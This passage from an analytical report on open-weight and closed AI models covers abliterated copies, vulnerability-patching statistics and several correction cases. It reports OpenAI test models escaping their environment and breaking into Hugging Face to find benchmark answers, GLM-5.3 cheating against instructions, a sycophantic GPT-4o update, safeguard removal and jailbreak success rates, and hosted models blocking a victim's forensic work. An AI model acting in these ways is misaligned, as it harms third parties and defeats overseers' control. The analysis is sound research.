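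Some of those downloads will have produced harmless portraits or nothing. But many of the variants showed signs of being intended for sexual images, and the people depicted had usually not consented. Publishing a derivative is much closer to causing harm here than with a text model that describes a crime, because the image itself is harmful.

### What hubs and payment companies achieved

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, hosted most of the variants in the Oxford study. In May 2025 it banned models that depict real people, after pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. These companies had influence because the site needed income, while the people who shared the models mostly did not. Their pressure did more than the licence terms set by the developers of the original image models.

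The ban also led users to put banned models on Hugging Face, more than 5,000 of them according to a July 2025 report by the news site 404 Media. That is far fewer than the Oxford team had counted, so the ban probably made such models harder to find. However, the two counts used different methods, and neither covers private exchanges.

Hubs could have a similar effect on text models. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so removing a few accounts would affect a large share of the supply. One of the three, Triangle104, had published 936 copies and disappeared from Hugging Face after the count. 10a Labs says copies of Triangle104's models persist elsewhere but does not report how many users could still download. Any of the other 1,000 or so accounts could recreate the compressed copies if the originals remain available.

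Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program Heretic, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if sites such as Hugging Face took down abliterated models. He compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. A hub that removed every abliterated model would also take them from people with lawful reasons to use them. Michigan Public mentions uses in security research, efforts to catch criminals, and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

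### From downloads to harms

For text models, the evidence of criminal use is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that the model gave useful help or that a crime followed. The lack of better evidence isn't reassuring, because these models run privately, but 43 million downloads isn't a measure of danger either.

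The counts show that thousands of the copies that the least-careful-derivative argument depends on do exist. They comply with most dangerous requests, and many will run on a home computer. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about eight billion parameters, which suits a mid-range graphics card. Those models are much weaker than the best open-weight ones, so their number is weak evidence about the risk from a more capable model. One working copy of the capable model would matter more to that risk than thousands of small ones.

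For user-side harm, it matters more that most people choose from a short list of models. Hosts rarely offer versions without safeguards, and the same few families dominate the exposed servers. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' collection was a classifier that detects explicit images, so people also use the hub to get protective tools. A few developers, hosts and programs such as Ollama could offer a corrected model to most new users. People who already have the old model would still have to replace it, and the scans suggest that many of them rarely update.

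## Whether defensive AI keeps ahead of attackers

Thousands of models without safeguards are already in circulation, and nobody can recall them. Defenders can still make them less useful to criminals by fixing the software that criminals would attack. Supporters of open release expect AI to speed up these repairs, and several large repair efforts in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the pace.

### The case for defenders

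Defenders can use every open model that attackers can, and sometimes better ones, because the developer of a leading closed model can give security teams access first. Defenders can also read their own private source code, study their logs and try out fixes on a test machine, while an intruder has to work out much about the system from outside. Open models give defenders tools that no supplier can withhold in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it analysed the July break-in. Once defenders remove a flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it, however capable their models become.

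Test results give limited support to the idea that information about the target helps. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the technology company noze, cites results for an older model, GPT-4.1, which succeeded in 3.5% of cases with the least information and 17.1% with the most. But the fullest information included the patch itself, which attackers can also read once a project publishes it.

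Much of the argument depends on timing. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would match the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release such models without safeguards. Anthropic hoped that defenders could use that time to gain a permanent advantage. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had proposed the same general strategy in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The essay describes the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone as an "adaptation buffer", which society should use to prepare.

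The blogger Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to the more extreme danger of AI systems turning against people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he observes that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. He argues that if the closed models are safe and an open one is not, the closed models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare, and defenders will keep an advantage afterwards. But the closed models may not be safe, since Alexander also says that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe.

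For criminal misuse, Alexander relies more on politics. He expects the first serious attacks to frighten governments into banning open models long before the damage becomes catastrophic. But a ban at that point would mainly stop new releases and leave the model used in the attacks in circulation.

### One opening against many repairs

Critics reply that an attacker needs only one opening, while defenders have to repair many. This is often true of the first break-in, but an intruder may then have to gain administrator access, reach other machines and avoid detection, and defenders can stop the attack at any of these stages. Open models could weaken these later defenses too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a privately run model could transform it by helping with many tasks. GLM-5.2 is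 an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of land invasions and software attacks to study what happens when both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels. An army too small to guard a whole border leaves gaps, so when both armies are small, extra troops help the invader more. The gaps close once the defender has enough troops to cover the entire border.

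As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them, independently of each other. On average, attackers will find 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that defenders miss.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number that only attackers find | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
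| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools for both sides help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and defenders return to their starting position only when both sides find 99%. The calculation is too pessimistic in that people who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only attackers know about. But it also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, even if they have not repaired it, which is too optimistic. If attackers found 99 of 100 flaws and defenders had repaired only one in eight of those, attackers would still have about 87 openings.

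### Project Glasswing

Maintainers have patched roughly one in eight of the flaws reported through the open-source part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. The project began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before any public release. It announced about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

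Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own code in about a month. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that other people maintain, and progress there has been much slower. Anthropic (2026) tracks these findings on a dashboard, which showed the following counts on 2 November.

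| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94% of the models' findings that they reviewed, but 3,225 reports went to maintainers without review. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, or less than 2% of the possible flaws, and operators would still have to install those patches.

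The 12% patch rate will probably rise, because more than half of the reports went out after early September and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. But even if all 629 patches were for the roughly 2,300 earlier reports, maintainers would have patched only 27% of those.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with a ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings. His September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way. Another 18 flaws had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

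Garrity repeated the exercise in November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. It listed 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September and about a third of the dashboard's figure. Garrity had suggested earlier that such mismatches might come from using AI to compile the ledger without enough review.

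Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic keeps most details secret until maintainers have had time to respond. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company was asking people to trust it. The secrecy is justified, but it means that the most favourable figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its model. Even so, on either count of patches, AI has found flaws far faster than open-source maintainers have repaired them.

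### Z.ai's ledger and DARPA's competition

Z.ai opened its own ledger on 14 August, when it announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Four days later, according to noze, the ledger listed 2,436 findings, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were still confidential. It rated 1,097 of them as high or critical. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the number of affected open-source projects at 269.

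These figures are a poor measure of repair, because findings are normally kept confidential until there is a fix, and a public finding may not have a patch. They don't measure one model's ability either. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of the findings, and most of the others came from a second company and from university laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai. But the ledger suggests that outside teams will organise around an open developer's models, much as Anthropic's partners did around a closed one.

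DARPA, the US defence research agency, had earlier tested whether AI could write the repairs as well. In its AI Cyber Challenge, seven finalist teams built systems that searched for flaws and patched them without human help. In the final round in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA estimated that each task cost about $152 on average.

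So the price of computing is probably not what delays open-source fixes. The contest's organisers had planted most of the flaws and could check a patch against a known answer. Without one, a maintainer has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether the patch removes it completely, and whether the patch will break something users rely on.

Companies can make more of these decisions quickly when they own the code. Anthropic reported that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after it launched a tool for this. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished reviewing them. A customer who does this gets the fix sooner but takes on the risk that it is faulty.

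### What maintainers can handle

Maintainers were complaining about the volume of reports within weeks of Glasswing's launch. Jeremy Stanley coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects. In the public mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs for internet address lookup seemed to face similar floods of reports.

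By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, according to the company's progress report. The number of patched flaws on the dashboard rose by about 200 between early September and early November. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the reports they already have, although some will turn out to be duplicates or harmless.

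Checking whether a reported flaw is real takes time even when it isn't. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool built into a vast number of products. In November he said he had received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. The share that were real flaws was far below the security firms' 94%, perhaps because those firms had not screened the reports, or because curl's maintainers had already dealt with most of the easier flaws.

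Anthropic was short of reviewers, so it offered a scanner that maintainers can run themselves, but they have to sort the results. Garrity objects that this moves the burden onto the people Glasswing was supposed to help. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an industry project that will help maintainers process reports. After Heartbleed, funding for full-time developers helped OpenSSL a great deal, and more funding of that kind would probably help most projects now more than another scanner would.

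### How long the lead lasts

If repairs are slow, it matters a lot how far closed models are ahead of open ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder noted that the open models are also much cheaper to run.

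The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months before GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's own figures from August, GLM-5.3 matched the leading closed models at triggering known flaws but was well behind at building working attacks. The lag therefore depends on the skill, and it seems to be longer for building working attacks, which is the more dangerous one.

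An illustrative calculation shows how much the narrower gap could matter. Suppose that defenders start patching a flaw when a closed model finds it, and that operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. After two months 50% are still exposed, after four months 25%, and after six months 12.5%. If there were 10,000 systems to begin with, an open model that arrived after six months and could find the same flaw would still have 1,250 targets. In general:

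share still exposed = 0.5^(months of patching ÷ 2)

| Lead over open models | Exposed if patching starts at once | Exposed if the fix takes two months to write |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 25% |
| 7 months | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| 10 months | 3.1% | 6.3% |

Every two months that maintainers spend checking a report and writing the fix doubles the share of systems still exposed after six months. The exposed share also rarely falls so steadily. After Heartbleed, patching nearly stopped while thousands of sites remained vulnerable. If operators never patched a tenth of the systems, 21% would still be exposed after six months instead of 12.5%. On these assumptions, a short delay before release does little. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it, and in that time the exposed share would fall only to about 85%.

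The danger from the 12.5% of systems that are still exposed depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal looking for any victim can search for those systems, but someone who wants to break into one particular bank has only a one-in-eight chance that it is among them.

Only some defenders have this lead. Glasswing's 200 or so partners could use Mythos Preview before the public had anything like it, but a small software project outside the programme benefits only if someone else checks its code. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Defenders also have to check their code again with each stronger model, because it may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

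### Attackers also read patches

When a fix is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. This used to take a skilled person's time. In November 2026, Google's security researchers reported that at least one criminal or state operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security. Defenders who use a six-month lead to publish fixes therefore also show attackers the flaws, and operators who are slow to update may be attacked well before an equally capable open model appears.

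It is also becoming harder to keep flaws secret until they are fixed. In the mailing-list discussion, Lang (2026), of the Linux company Red Hat, argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because another person asking a similar question will get a similar answer. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that different researchers independently rediscovered several AI-found flaws in OpenSSH, the program that many administrators use to log in to servers remotely, so the OpenSSH team decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. A week later, Hackaday reported that two other serious flaws, in the programming languages PHP and Java, had leaked before their planned announcements that autumn, and the developers had to hurry their fixes out.

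Attacks have so far grown much less than the number of known flaws. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. About 95,000 flaws had received CVE numbers, but only about 200 of them had been added to CISA's list of flaws with confirmed attacks. The number of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year was no higher than a year earlier, according to VulnCheck figures discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026).

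This is the best evidence on the defenders' side, and it undercuts the more dramatic predictions of 2026. However, such lists include only attacks that someone noticed, which can take a while. A suspected Chinese espionage group, for example, used an unknown flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed. The figures also count flaws rather than victims, so they would not show a rise in break-ins that use the same few flaws. The VulnCheck data also end in June, only two weeks after the release of GLM-5.2.

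### Biology and the case for adaptation

Software is probably the easiest case for defenders, because a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. Amodei argued in his July post on Anthropic's website that biological countermeasures could take years. If an open model could help people make a dangerous virus and an effective countermeasure took two years, defenders with a six-month lead would still have no countermeasure for 18 months. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and AI speeds up only some of this work.

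Alexander is less worried about the near future. He points out that most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and that among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median killed nobody. He reasons that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and that governments would react to the first deaths. He concedes that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so quickly that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. The median is also a poor measure of a danger that comes almost entirely from the rare worst case.

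People can set up some biological defenses before a particular threat appears. DNA suppliers can screen orders now, and builders can install better air filters without knowing which virus to expect. *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a general case for speeding up technologies like these, which favour defense over attack. Amodei's objection only partly applies to them, because protection installed beforehand does not have to keep pace with the attacker. But people still have to install it in time, and preparing for a pandemic that may never come is harder to fund than patching software.

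Jamie Bernardi and colleagues developed a broader version in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, so society should also reduce the harm it causes once it has spread. They propose measures to prevent harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For a fraudulent email campaign, a bank might require a second form of identification, block a suspicious transfer and refund customers who still lose money.

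A commentary in Lawfare goes further and calls attempts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It says governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into securing government and private systems. Adaptation is clearly necessary for models already released, since no other option is left. But timing still matters. The patching example supports adaptation only because the open model arrives after six months rather than on the first day, so delaying the release of the most capable weights and speeding up repair support each other.

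### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has delivered

The industry's main attempt to organize defense around open models is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July. It started with nearly 40 companies and later listed more than 100. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia promised that the group would use open technologies to repair and disclose vulnerabilities and would build a shared set of defensive tools.

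| Item | State by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| NOOA, Nvidia's framework for testing and auditing AI agents | Code available on GitHub |
| SAFE, an exchange for confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses | Proposal open for comment |
| Members' own tools, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors file format | Contributed or publicised by members; some predate the alliance |
| Open weights for SpaceXAI's Grok models | Planned |
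| Joint repair and disclosure of vulnerabilities | Announced as an aim |

NOOA is useful but narrow. It makes the behaviour of an AI agent, meaning a model and the program that gives it tools and carries out its actions, easier to trace and control. The Linux Foundation welcomed it in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) as a way to make agents easier to govern. SAFE might eventually matter more, because it would warn affected companies about each other's failures and turn repeated ones into shared controls. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, described SAFE's presentation at a security conference in early August. A month later, SAFE was still the only proposal listed on the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, which gave no count of flaws repaired.

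A few months is a short time for a coalition of this size, and its members may be doing more through their own products. But its tools are voluntary, and anyone who runs a model locally can remove them, as Gene Moody of the software company Action1 pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. The alliance's promise to repair vulnerabilities jointly is more relevant to defending against attackers, but that work depends on the same overstretched maintainers who are still working through Glasswing's reports.

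## Four cases of correction and its absence, 2025 to 2026

Maintainers can repair ordinary software without knowing which AI model an attacker will use against it. Correcting the model itself depends much more on who controls it. In 2025 and 2026, a developer rolled back a closed model within days, and a government order took another closed model offline. In a third case, closed models broke into a company, which then used an open model to investigate. In the fourth, outsiders weakened the safeguards of a powerful open-weight model soon after its release.

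Cases like these can show that something is possible, how quickly people acted and how many users an action reached, but not how often such things happen, because quiet repairs and undetected failures are rarely reported. They also can't settle whether open or closed release does more good overall, since nobody knows what would have happened under the other approach. Most of the details come from companies describing their own conduct or a competitor's product.

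### The GPT-4o update and gpt-oss-120b

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished installing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Within days, users were posting examples of the model praising bad ideas and risky decisions. OpenAI wrote in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

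Only OpenAI could change the model. Late on Sunday 27 April, it altered the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was gone about four days after it had reached everyone. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users, and none of them had to do anything to receive the correction, though it came too late for people who had already acted on bad advice.

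This fault was obvious in ordinary conversation, so users didn't need the weights to notice it. Explaining it would have been harder for them. OpenAI traced it partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a cause that outsiders could not have confirmed from the answers alone.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and released the update.

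OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b just over three months after this failure. It had tested the model for misuse, but a developer can only test for faults it has thought of, and the GPT-4o update shows that a well-funded company can miss a serious one. If gpt-oss-120b had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published better weights and asked hosting companies to switch, which might have protected many ordinary users within days. Firms with their own copies and makers of derivatives would have had to act for themselves.

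OpenAI paid outsiders to look for faults after the release. *Introducing gpt-oss* announced a contest focused on the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with a $500,000 prize fund.

OpenAI's control over ChatGPT had also let it send the faulty update to everyone in about a day. A company running gpt-oss-120b on its own servers would get a new version only if it chose to install one, and it could test that version first. For a business that needs its software to behave consistently, this is a safeguard against a developer's mistakes.

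Users may also want to keep a model that its developer wants to replace. Many were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner even after the rollback. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, subscribers protested and the company brought GPT-4o back within days. Users of an open-weight model could have kept using the old version without asking. This protects them from unwelcome changes but also lets them keep a version that is bad for them, so not every user would adopt a correction meant to protect them.

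### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a much broader withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

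Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to make sure it complied with the order, although the order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived. Both models were offline for nearly three weeks, while the company's other models stayed available.

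It is less clear who had found a problem, or how serious it was. The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

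If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension removed very little risk, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it from another model. Defenders also ask models every day to find and fix flaws. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down a fault in its newest product, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for judging whether the response was proportionate.

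Anthropic already had narrower ways to respond to a jailbreak. It said that probably no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks, so it tries to make them limited or expensive and watches for successful ones to shut them down. Partly for this purpose, it requires Fable customers' data to be stored for 30 days. A closed developer can use such records to fix a specific weakness or suspend an individual account. The government's order led instead to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

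Much of the disruption fell on legitimate users. Americans outside the order's scope lost access along with everyone else, and businesses had to move their work to another model or wait. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes concern about the reliability of American AI services and an opening for Chinese competitors.

The suspension shows that central correction can work within hours across a whole customer base. It also shows that whoever has legal power over the developer can use the same mechanism, and that a mistaken decision reaches everyone just as fast. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a process might reduce mistaken suspensions of closed models, but it would not help anyone withdraw an open one.

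### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 closed models caused harm while still under their developer's control. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, to reach the internet from the test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions and broke into its systems to find them.

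Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders got in through a malicious dataset and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the whole campaign lasted roughly four and a half days.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alarms, flagged the break-in. OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity on its own side. Hugging Face closed the openings, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. When it published its account on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the ones responsible five days later.

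Hugging Face used AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. Its staff first tried closed commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. A month earlier, the government had suspended Fable because it apparently thought the model's safeguards were too easy to bypass.

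The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face estimated that AI agents let them do in hours what would usually take days. Because the staff ran the model themselves, the attack data and the credentials in it also never left the company. This would have been an advantage even if the closed models had not refused the requests.

The case is good evidence that an open-weight model can give defenders access when they urgently need it. Hugging Face did not have to persuade a supplier that it was the victim, and the model was capable enough for the job. The company advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an attack. It also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

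Closed developers can solve part of this problem by vetting defenders in advance. After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which OpenAI says will help Hugging Face use OpenAI's models to improve its defenses. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, the models might have refused fewer of its requests, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Smaller organisations may have neither this status nor the machines to run a large open-weight model, so they could be left without help from either closed or open models.

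The incident provides almost no evidence about correcting open models. Nobody found a fault in GLM-5.2, repaired it or tried to get a repair into other people's copies. The models that did the damage were closed, and OpenAI could still act on them. It deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype that had taken part, and barred researchers from using it. But these measures came after Hugging Face's own team had detected and stopped the break-in.

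OpenAI's control over its models did not make them safe. The company removed some of their protections for the test, then failed to contain the models. Supporters of open models can fairly cite this as evidence that closed developers are also a source of danger, but it doesn't show that open models would be easier to correct.

Some effects spread beyond the two companies. The models used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI found a few similar cases from other tests. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to the program's maker, but the closed developer's failure still left an ordinary software-patching problem, because other organisations that run Artifactory would generally have to install the fix themselves.

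Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered the public models on its site. If they had, the consequences could have been much wider, because so many people download open models from that one site.

### GLM-5.3 before and after release

Z.ai recognised that GLM-5.3 could be dangerous before releasing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai then delayed the release of the weights for two weeks to test the model with selected partners and strengthen its safeguards.

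| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and begins access for selected security partners |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| Within days of launch | Other developers publish versions with weakened safeguards |
| 17 September | CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, publishes its assessment |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its test results |
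| Late October | Irregular, an AI security research firm, publishes further results |

During the two weeks, Z.ai had much the same control as a closed developer. It could choose who used the model and change the weights in response to what the partners found. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

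Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. Of these protections, only the training comes with every download, because it is part of the weights.

The licence also gives Z.ai little control, at least over the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. Z.ai released that model under the MIT licence, whose main condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The licence does not forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards, so Z.ai gave up even the weak option of suing over broken usage rules.

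### What the government and Anthropic found

CAISI's assessment came about three weeks after the model's weights were released. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released up to then. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models on a combination of tests. Some of those American models were available only to vetted users, so for everyone else the gap between GLM-5.3 and the closed models they could use may have been smaller.

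The assessment came too late to affect downloaded copies, but it could still serve as a warning to defenders and influence hosts or later releases. NIST (2026), the standards agency that includes CAISI, had warned in July that people who run an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. It gave this warning about GLM-5.2, which it found potentially more resistant to hostile prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

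*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) presented Anthropic's findings twelve days after CAISI published its own. In simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The comparison is useful for choosing between the two products, but it partly reflects how the models were released, since customers cannot modify Claude's weights.

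Anthropic's researchers also made a version of GLM-5.3 with weaker safeguards, using about $4,400 of computing. According to Kumari, the share of requests that the model refused fell from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests. Its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. This agrees with the earlier experiments on Llama and Qwen models.

Several developers published their own altered copies within days of the launch, so anyone who wanted one did not have to spend $4,400. Waiting for a central correction would have been futile, because these copies were already public by the time CAISI and Anthropic reported. The copies may differ in quality, and their existence doesn't show that anyone used them for crime.

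The model's ability makes those copies more worrying than most of the thousands of small ones already on Hugging Face. Anthropic used the ExploitBench benchmark to test whether models could build complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. On another of Anthropic's benchmarks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none.

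### How far to trust the findings

Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, points out that Anthropic was testing a cheaper competitor while preparing to go public. Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself, and it had an interest in finding that its own safeguards held.

Other evaluators support at least part of its account. Anthropic said its findings on the model's ability broadly matched CAISI's. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. GLM-5.3 therefore seems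 highly capable for an open model but weaker than the best closed models at long attacks.

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, but Anthropic found that it refused a direct malicious request. The results may be compatible, because a model may treat a task in a security test differently from an openly criminal request. They suggest that many attackers would not need a copy with its safeguards removed, because the original already complies with much of what they want.

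Irregular also found a fault that legitimate users would want repaired. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate set of evaluations in which Irregular told the model not to reproduce computer code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, which let it reach correct answers. A company that relied on GLM-5.3 to follow restrictions on its programming work could have the same problem.

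Irregular published its finding of the fault about two months after the weights came out. Z.ai could correct it in its own service or in a new release, and firms with private copies would at least have a reason to switch.

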